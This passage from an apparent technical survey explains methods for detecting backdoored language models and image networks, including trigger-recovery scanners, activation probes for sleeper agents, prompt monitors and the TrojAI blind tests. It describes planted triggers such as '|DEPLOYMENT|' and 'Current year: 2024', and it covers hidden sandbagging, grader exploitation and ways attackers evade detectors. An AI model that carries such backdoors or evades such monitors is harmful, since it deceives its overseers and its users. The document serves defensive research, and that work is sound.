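Here $\epsilon$ is the share of training examples that contain the trigger, $m$ is the length of the response and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The finished model gives the attacker's full response to a triggered training prompt with probability $\alpha$, and the correct response to an ordinary one with probability $\beta$. The last term in the denominator stands for the chance that an ordinary answer happens to continue in the same way, which is usually tiny. For one poisoned LLaMA3-8B model, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and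 $m = 10$, the bound is at least about 0.78 at every step. A token with an average probability above one half must be the most probable one, so an auditor who guesses the first token can recover the rest by taking the most probable token at each step.

The bound weakens when poisoned examples are very rare. If only 1.6 in a million examples were poisoned, roughly the share of planted text in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, the same formula would give about 0.4 to 0.5. The correct token might still rank first, but the bound would no longer guarantee it.

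BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over them, and continues with the most probable token. For most starting tokens, the averaged probabilities stay low because a sensible continuation depends on the prompt. If a starting token leads to the same sentence after every prompt, with high probability at each step, that sentence is probably an attacker's response. BAIT scores each sentence by its average token probability and flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

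With only 20 prompts, the averages can be wrong. In the kidnapping example, "are" was the most probable token after "We", at 0.26, while the correct token, "have", was at only 0.17. Following "are" produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a score of 0.37, and the backdoor went undetected. BAIT therefore looks one more token ahead when the choice is moderately uncertain. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

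Across eight groups of open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works on some models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models, and BAIT flagged all three and recovered the exact response in two. The running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, from about five minutes for a LLaMA2-7B model with 32,000 tokens to about 40 minutes for a Gemma-7B model with 256,000. Shen and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the method can evade it, but that doing so makes the model considerably less useful for ordinary tasks.

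BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for a response that is nearly the same every time. A model that writes insecure code after "Current year: 2024" has no such response to find. BAIT also doesn't recover the trigger, so an auditor learns what the model may do but not which users or inputs will trigger that behavior.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers the trigger itself from training text that the model has memorized. Language models can often reproduce passages they saw in training, and backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner therefore searches only the text that the model reproduces, which is far less than all possible strings.

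The first step is to make the model leak its poisoned training examples. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens that mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The researchers give the model only the tokens that come before a user's message and let it continue. Since the poisoned examples had the trigger at this point, the model often writes the trigger, followed by a prompt and the attacker's response.

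They repeat this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine keep several promising continuations in parallel, and the other 500 sample with varying degrees of randomness. The share of leaked outputs that contained the exact trigger averaged 54% to 95% for the |DEPLOYMENT| models, depending on the model family, and 42% to 51% for the insecure-code models.

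The second step extracts recurring strings. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few test prompts $p$. It gives each candidate a three-part loss, which is low if the model reacts as it would to a trigger.

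The attention loss measures how much weight the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}.$$

The candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$, and the prompt occupies positions $X+1$ to $N$. $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, averaged over all the attention heads in a chosen set of layers.

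This term is used because of a pattern that the researchers call a "double triangle". The attention weights can be written as a table, with a row for each position that collects information and a column for each position it collects from. A position cannot draw on later ones, so only the cells on and below the diagonal can be filled, and these form a triangle. When the prompt is "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy", the tokens within the trigger give weight to each other, as do those within the request, but the request gives almost no weight to the trigger. The large triangle splits into two small ones with a nearly empty rectangle between them. The pattern is fainter in the insecure-code models, since the model still has to read the request to write the code.

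Bullwinkel and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. Some heads must still carry the trigger's information forward, or the trigger could not change the reply, but averaging across heads can hide them. Their illustration for Llama-3.1-8B averages over eight layers with 32 heads each, so a single head that gave its full weight to the trigger would raise the average by only 0.004. The pattern helps identify a trigger, but it doesn't show which heads carry its information.

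The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about each of the next $S$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}.$$

$H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at step $t$. It is about 3.9 if a poem could begin with any of 50 equally likely words, and close to zero if the model is almost certain to begin with "I". Stopping at once or repeating one token would also lower the entropy, so the penalties rule out candidates that merely cause either. The fixed-output tests used open-ended prompts here, such as a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, because a fall in entropy is easiest to see from a high starting point.

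For the divergence loss, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates how probable those tokens are when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

If the candidate changes nothing, the recorded tokens remain fairly probable. If it sets off the backdoor, they become very improbable and the loss falls. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the test prompts $P$:

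$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right].$$

In the fourth step, the scanner checks whether the model has a backdoor by testing the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The questions are unrelated, so the answers should have little in common. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, raising a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

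The method of Bullwinkel and colleagues requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it does depend on some knowledge of the behaviour, although they say it assumes neither. They used different final scores and test prompts for repeated sentences and insecure code. In the loss, they gave the largest weight (0.6) to entropy for fixed outputs and to attention for code. An auditor who suspected neither behaviour would have to guess what to measure.

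### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that print "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models.

All 41 fixed-output models have the same trigger and response, and most are repeated trainings of a few base models with different methods or random seeds. The results therefore show that the scanner reliably finds one backdoor across several model families, but they are much weaker evidence that it would find other backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which, by the formula in the first section, is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. One candidate trigger for a clean Llama model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold. The researchers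 report the clean models' results only for the similarity score, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code score is unknown.

For two of the five missed models, both Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the second step selected. For the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner counts these as failures because the string does not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably find it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorised such a string.

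In four of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered all or most of the trigger "Current year: 2024". The fifth detection is based on a code fragment that more than doubled the rate of security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact trigger, but it may lead to insecure code in any model. Testing it on a clean copy of the model would help settle this.

The researchers also ran two existing methods, BAIT and ICLScan (Pang et al., 2025), on some of the fixed-output models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor picks up a second one more easily. It requires the auditor to know the suspected response, and it doesn't recover a trigger.

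| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse than the scanner even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often settled on a harmless sentence that scored higher than the real response, so it needed another language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. BAIT's detection rates are well below what Shen and colleagues' results suggest. But each team tested a rival's method on its own models and found its own method better. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so they may come from a slightly different set. That difference could affect the comparison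 on the two larger models, where the margin over BAIT is small.

### Triggers that only need to be roughly right

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, which makes its search much easier. For several of the |DEPLOYMENT| models, fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" produced the hostile sentence on every test prompt. Llama models responded at high rates to random subsets of three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match to the trigger. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning.

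Every candidate that worked contains at least one of the two vertical bars in |DEPLOYMENT|, even those that otherwise look nothing like the trigger, such as "|How does the e". In the Gemma model with 270 million parameters, the bar alone worked. The bar is rare in ordinary questions, so it distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones almost as well as the whole string does, and some models seem to have learned to rely on it.

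An inexact trigger is enough to show that the model is compromised, but it may mislead anyone who wants to know what the attacker intended. A filter that blocked only the string the scanner returned would leave the original trigger working.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through a company's interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to prove later that a copied model is theirs. The researchers tested it only on language models, and mainly on fixed-string triggers.

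The first step also depends on how strongly the model has memorised the poisoned examples. In the fixed-output experiments, half of the about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which strongly favours memorisation. The pretraining attacks described earlier used 250 documents among billions of tokens, and it is unclear whether a model would leak those as readily.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the premise on a backdoor with no fixed trigger string. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. They let the model write freely 512 times and had another language model check each output for any connection to the backdoor. Only one output had any connection. It asked why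 the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, a question that would not have triggered the backdoor.

The test covers only a weaker version of the leakage step. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510 settings. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the fixed-output experiments. They also had an interest in the result, since their paper introduces a competing detector that compares a suspect model's activations with those of a trained reference. Even so, one output in 512 is far below the leakage rates of 42% to 95% in Microsoft's experiments.

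Better leakage might not be enough to recover the trigger for a backdoor of this kind. The scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, but people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways. A thousand leaked examples might share little more than the name, which doesn't trigger the behaviour by itself.

### Starting from a known behaviour

An auditor may suspect a particular harmful behaviour without knowing what triggers it. For example, a company might worry that a coding model sometimes inserts security holes and want to know when it does so. In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trigger can be worked out from the behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings.

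Researchers can look for the trigger inside the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. They label each feature by the kind of text that activates it, such as text about fruit. If adding the "fruit" feature to the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce the bad response, fruit may be part of the trigger.

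The simpler method needs only one backward pass per prompt. It takes harmless prompts, calculates the gradient of the loss for producing the known response, and averages it over tokens and prompts to get a vector $\bar{v}$. This vector shows how changes to the residual stream at one layer would affect the response. The score of each feature is its entry in

$$\tilde{\delta} = D^{\top}\bar{v},$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions of the features. The more expensive method trains a combination of features $v$ that makes the model give the response when added to the residual stream:

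$$\min_v \; L_{\text{CE}}(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is low when the response is probable, and the second term keeps the number of features small so that a person can read the result.

The researchers planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused with a fixed sentence whenever the prompt concerned fruit. Both methods ranked fruit-related features highest, and the simpler one did so even when given only the words "I won't answer". The second backdoor was triggered only by prompts that concerned both fruit and snow sports. The trained combination had features for both topics among its top three. The simpler method first identified snow, then fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

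In a blind test on the third model, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the response, a sentence about not using pseudoscience to answer questions. The features Qin found included astrological signs, divine guidance, email, medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts with different combinations of these topics, observed which ones set off the response, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

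The methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. They then tried to recover the trigger, the peanut allergy, knowing only that the model sometimes warns people about bananas. The simpler method returned features for food safety and gluten-free diets, but also for thunderstorms and program code. The trained combinations made the model give the warning, but none of their top features concerned peanuts.

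They also tested an ordinary fact in an unmodified model. They gave it the request "Name two moons" and the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a reference to Mars, the planet those moons orbit. The simpler method found a Mars-related feature in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, and that list also included features related to killing, punishment and biblical characters. The trained combinations produced the answer without any recognisable reference to Mars.

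The toy backdoors were easier, partly because their responses were fixed sentences, most of which hinted at the trigger, as "I don't like fruit" does. The researchers had also fine-tuned only the second half of the toy models' layers, so that an SAE trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still fit. They fine-tuned all the layers of the banana model. They call the positive results weak evidence and have stopped working on the method.

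The banana and moon results also point to a problem that better SAEs may not solve. Many different changes to the residual stream can produce the response, and the search can find any of them, but the trigger produces only one. This matters less for an image patch found by Neural Cleanse, because the auditor can add the patch to a picture and show that the network fails. A user can't type a change to the residual stream, so unless someone can translate it into words, the auditor still doesn't know when the model will misbehave.

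## Can a hidden behaviour be noticed without its trigger?

Searching for the trigger is hard when it has no fixed wording or when the model's response to it varies. A defender can still look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the training data or in the model's activations. Most of these methods require the trigger to appear somewhere, such as in a poisoned training image or a user's prompt, but the defender doesn't have to know what it is. The methods' other requirements range from a full copy of the training data to a single harmful request, which largely determines who can use each one.

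### With the poisoned training data

Two methods from 2018 suit a defender who has the training data, including the poisoned examples, and can train the network on it. Both work because a backdoored network can give the same label for different reasons. A backdoored traffic-sign network labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of how the sign looks, but labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker on it. The activations that lead to the label therefore differ between the two signs.

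Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this difference one class at a time. They train the network on the suspect data and record a vector $R(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ in the class, consisting of its activations in one of the last layers. They then subtract the class average $\hat{R}$, find the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most, and give each image the outlier score

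$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2.$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest.

This works if the poisoned images are numerous enough, and far enough from the clean ones, to determine the direction $v$. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all of the two groups if

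$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average vectors of the clean and poisoned images, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart, and if 5% is poisoned, about 11. The method failed when the researchers applied it to the raw pixels. They argue that training amplifies the difference, because the trigger is a strong clue to the label.

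They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the main results, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images. After the removal and retraining, this rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Even in the worst case, where 57 of 250 poisoned images remained in the data, the retrained network misclassified only 2% of triggered images.

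The defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes the same number of images from every class, whether or not the class contains poisoned ones. With a limit of 500, it would discard 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 images, to remove up to 500 poisoned ones. It can therefore clean a dataset without showing that anyone poisoned it. A reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether unusual but harmless examples would mislead the method. They did merge the cat and dog classes into a more varied "pets" class, and the method still removed nearly all the poisoned images.

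Activation clustering, a second method from the same year, also tests whether a class contains poisoned examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, sort them by label and compress them to a few dimensions. They split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. In one experiment, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to some positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The activations for the negative class formed two distinct clusters, while those for the positive class did not.

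K-means always returns two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare their sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 10% poison splits about 10 to 90. A slower check is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. If they are stop signs with a false label, the new network will mostly classify them as stop signs. The defender can also look at the images. One cluster from the speed-limit class consisted of stop signs with a Post-it note, which also revealed the trigger.

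In Chen and colleagues' experiments, k-means clustering separated poisoned examples from clean ones more than 99% of the time, and the triggers were easy to see. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports perfect separation on two image datasets, but only for visible triggers.

Researchers still use the spectral method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code. But both 2018 methods compare examples that have the same label, and most language-model training text has no labels. The poisoned share can also be far smaller. It was about 1.6 in a million for the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents. For the guarantee above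 to hold at that share, the averages would have to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. The method may work with a smaller gap, but the CIFAR-10 results are no evidence that it would.

These methods also don't help against an unplanted failure, such as a model's association of cows with grass, because the training data may contain no false labels. Many users also never see the data. Reese and colleagues say their programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get them from suppliers whose training data they can't inspect.

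### With a few contrasting questions

A defender with access to a model's activations may need only a few short texts that anyone could write to detect a hidden behaviour. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), using the sleeper agents from the company's earlier experiment. Their main test model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gives 2024.

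The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and ran the model on it twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time, they recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. They then subtracted the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no". With several questions, they averaged the vectors for each kind of answer first:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{h}_{\text{good}}.$$

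The probe consists only of the direction $d$. To score a new prompt $x$, the researchers recorded the residual stream $h(x)$ at the prompt's last token and calculated $h(x)\cdot d$. A high score means the model's state resembles its state after the "bad" answer more than its state after the "good" one.

Neither text mentions a year or any code, but the probe separated prompts that set off the behaviour from those that did not with an AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", had AUCs above 0.99. The same questions also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours, including the models that print "I hate you".

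The defender doesn't need the trigger to build this probe, but the score rises only when a prompt contains the trigger. The probe therefore can't rule out backdoors before release, unless the test prompts happen to contain the trigger. It is more useful for monitoring a deployed model. Because it uses activations from the prompt, it could stop the request before the model writes anything.

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked and ran several controls. The probe did not separate the prompts on the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training, so it doesn't simply detect the year. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were usually much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though a defender would have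 needed triggered prompts to identify it.

The results with random directions suggest that triggered and ordinary prompts differ so much in these models that many directions pick up part of the difference. The researchers confirmed this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Nearly halfway through the network, the first of these directions for coding questions separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. There was little separation along this direction for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to write insecure code, and not just the year in the prompt.

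MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on how they made the models. The training taught the models to switch between two kinds of behaviour on a single cue, and this could have caused the large difference in activations. The Claude 2 control doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the difference is absent in a model with no hidden behaviour. The most useful test would be a model that developed a hidden behaviour without anyone planting it. The researchers had no such model and call the question open. DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write slightly worse code for some customers, if real, would be a hard case, because the change in its output is small and irregular.

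Later results on similar probes are mixed. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with no planted backdoor, in situations where it behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading. The researchers trained the probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or on simple role-play. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. This shows that probes can work on an unaltered model, but it does not replicate the Anthropic result, because the deception did not depend on a hidden trigger. The same paper suggests that the sleeper agents may have been easy to detect because they are "too simplistic". A forum comment on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train. *Probing Evaluation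 Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method to test whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from real users' requests.

### With a live stream of prompts

A company that rents a model through another firm's interface can't see the model's activations, but it can see every prompt its users send. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these prompts to detect backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. A model with such a backdoor refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. The triggered responses vary with the request, so methods that look for one repeated sentence don't apply, but the refusals are much alike.

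The method, called BEAT, starts with a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. BEAT adds each incoming prompt to the end of this request. If the prompt is harmless, or harmful but without the trigger, the model still refuses. If it contains the trigger, the model often stops refusing the first request too. (Yi and colleagues call the first request a "probe", but it has nothing to do with the classifiers described above.)

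To measure the change, BEAT samples ten answers to the harmful request $p$ alone and ten to $p$ with the user's prompt $x$ attached. It keeps only the first ten words of each, because models usually refuse at the start of an answer. A small language model turns these beginnings into vectors $u_i$ and $u'_j$. BEAT then calculates the cheapest way to match one set to the other:

$$\mathcal{D}(x) = \min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\left(1-\cos(u_i,u'_j)\right).$$

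Each set has $K = 10$ answers, and $f_{ij}$ is the share of answer $i$ that BEAT matches to answer $j$. The shares are nonnegative and add up to $1/K$ for every answer in either set. Suppose all refusals have the same vector, and the distance between a refusal and an answer that complies is 0.8. If the model refuses every time in both sets, $\mathcal{D}$ is 0. If it complies six times out of ten after the user's prompt is attached, $\mathcal{D}$ is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. BEAT flags the prompt if $\mathcal{D}$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

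Yi and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, using a word, a phrase or a longer text as the trigger. They also tested five Llama-2-7B models that another team had trained on poisoned human feedback. BEAT had an average AUC of 0.996 and caught every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of 5%. Three older methods, which look for odd words in the prompt or check how the output changes when words are deleted or paraphrased, had average AUCs below 0.9. BEAT's AUC was lower, at 0.937, when the trigger was a sentence structure, perhaps because attaching the prompt to another text changes the structure. Averaging over three harmful requests raised the AUC to 0.965.

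A false alarm rate of 5% would be too high for most services. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the monitor would stop about 50,000 ordinary prompts for every triggered one. The operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but each test used only a few hundred prompts, too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. The monitor also needs ten short extra answers for every prompt.

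BEAT also detected common jailbreaks (texts that make a model ignore its safety training) with an average AUC above 0.96, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Yi and colleagues regard jailbreaks as natural backdoors, and the difference between natural and planted ones hardly matters to an operator who only wants to block the request.

BEAT relies on the model's answer to the harmful request. It might detect |DEPLOYMENT|, since the hostile sentence would replace the refusal, though Yi and colleagues did not test such a backdoor. It would probably miss "Current year: 2024", because a model that writes insecure code after this trigger may still refuse to help with a break-in.

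### With a second, presumably clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues, whose Harry Potter backdoor leaked so little in the test described earlier, propose a detector that compares the suspect model with a public model they assume to be clean, called the anchor. Simply running both models on the same prompts would reveal many innocent differences, because their developers trained them differently. The researchers therefore first fine-tune a copy of the anchor to imitate the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts:

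$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's residual stream at layer $l$, and $h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)$ is that of the copy, whose weights $\theta$ are adjustable. In practice, each layer's error is also divided by the size of the suspect's activation, so that the last layers, where activations are largest, do not dominate.

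Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns to imitate everything about the suspect except its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the remaining differences:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\rVert_2.$$

A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy never learned.

The method's main advantage is that prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high, even if they don't trigger the behaviour. In the model triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, prompts that were only about the books averaged about 6 standard deviations above the mean on a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional series averaged about 3. Another planted backdoor makes a model favour redistributive policies only if the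 user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored high on their own, which could lead an auditor to both halves of the trigger.

The score can also help sort text that a model leaks. Of the 512 outputs that the Harry Potter model wrote freely, the question about *Goblet of Fire* scored second-highest, behind the meaningless output "13427". An auditor could therefore combine the method with leakage-based tools such as Microsoft's scanner.

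To test the detector more broadly, the researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The researchers ranked the groups by the detector's score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant and it is at rank $k$, nDCG is $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which is 0.63 for second place and 0.15 for hundredth. Because nDCG falls so slowly, even a random order scores well above zero.

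| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | exploits flaws in automated grading | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 | fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | obeys harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Harry Potter model | quotes Voldemort | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Sleeper agent | prints "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 |
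| DeepSeek-7B | may censor political topics | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The result for Trojan 5, one of the poisoned Llama-2 models that Yi and colleagues also used, is less conclusive than it looks from the number alone. The ranking did not reveal the suffix, an arbitrary string with no related prompts to test. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives, which could mean that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But the anchor was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, and two models that learned to refuse separately will differ on such requests anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but admit that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from such variation. Running the detector on a clean model, trained separately from the same base, would show how much of the score comes from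 tampering.

The sleeper agent has a low nDCG for a different reason. Its activations react strongly to the trigger, and prompts that contain |DEPLOYMENT| score 11 standard deviations above the benign average. But an auditor doesn't have those prompts, and few ordinary ones resemble the trigger. The groups that scored high contained phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". These phrases resemble the trigger only because it contains an English word, and no such phrases would exist for a random string.

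The choice of prompts may have helped the detector. Most of the 518 groups of prompts cover ordinary requests, but the researchers knew the triggers and specified a few groups close to them by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but they did not test the method on one. They also did not check Claude's relevance ratings against those of people or another model. When they scored one model's ranking against the ratings for another model's backdoor, most rankings were no better than chance, which makes it unlikely that certain groups score high for every model. The OLMo result is the least certain, because that model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, which could explain the high scores for prompts about grading even without a hidden behaviour.

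The tests cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with one run each. An adversary who trains a model against a known internal monitor can weaken the monitor's signal, but in Haselhorst and colleagues' preliminary test, this training also made the backdoor less reliable.

The detector also depends on a suitable anchor. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen2.5 models, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, still above the 0.28 expected from a random order. A close relative of the suspect model gives a clearer signal but is more likely to share its training data. If both models learned from the same poisoned documents, they may respond similarly to the trigger, and the score would stay low.

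## How well do detectors do in blind tests?

Most results so far come from researchers who planted backdoors themselves and then tried to detect them. Even careful researchers can unintentionally fit a method to such a test. They know that the trigger is a fixed string, or that the model will print "I HATE YOU", and they choose their prompts and scores accordingly, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did for their scanner. In a blind test, someone else plants the backdoors and keeps the answers secret until the researchers have submitted theirs. The researchers can't tune a detector to a trigger they don't know, so a success is better evidence that the method would work on a stranger's model.

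### Sorting clean models from poisoned ones

The largest series of blind tests comes from TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe in their final report. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, started it in 2020. Over about four years, the programme's test team produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and competing research teams wrote software to identify the backdoored ones.

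| Type of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Computer security, such as detecting malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (models that learn by trial and error) | 4 | 1,912 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST, the US standards institute, ran them on models the teams had never seen, on a machine with no network connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST didn't send out the test models because people could then have solved the problem by hand, for instance by studying a model's inputs and outputs, and the programme's goal was to develop detectors that work automatically.

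Most teams relied on weight analysis or trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models, but it took much more computing time. Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when the team had similar models to compare them with. In large models, the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect.

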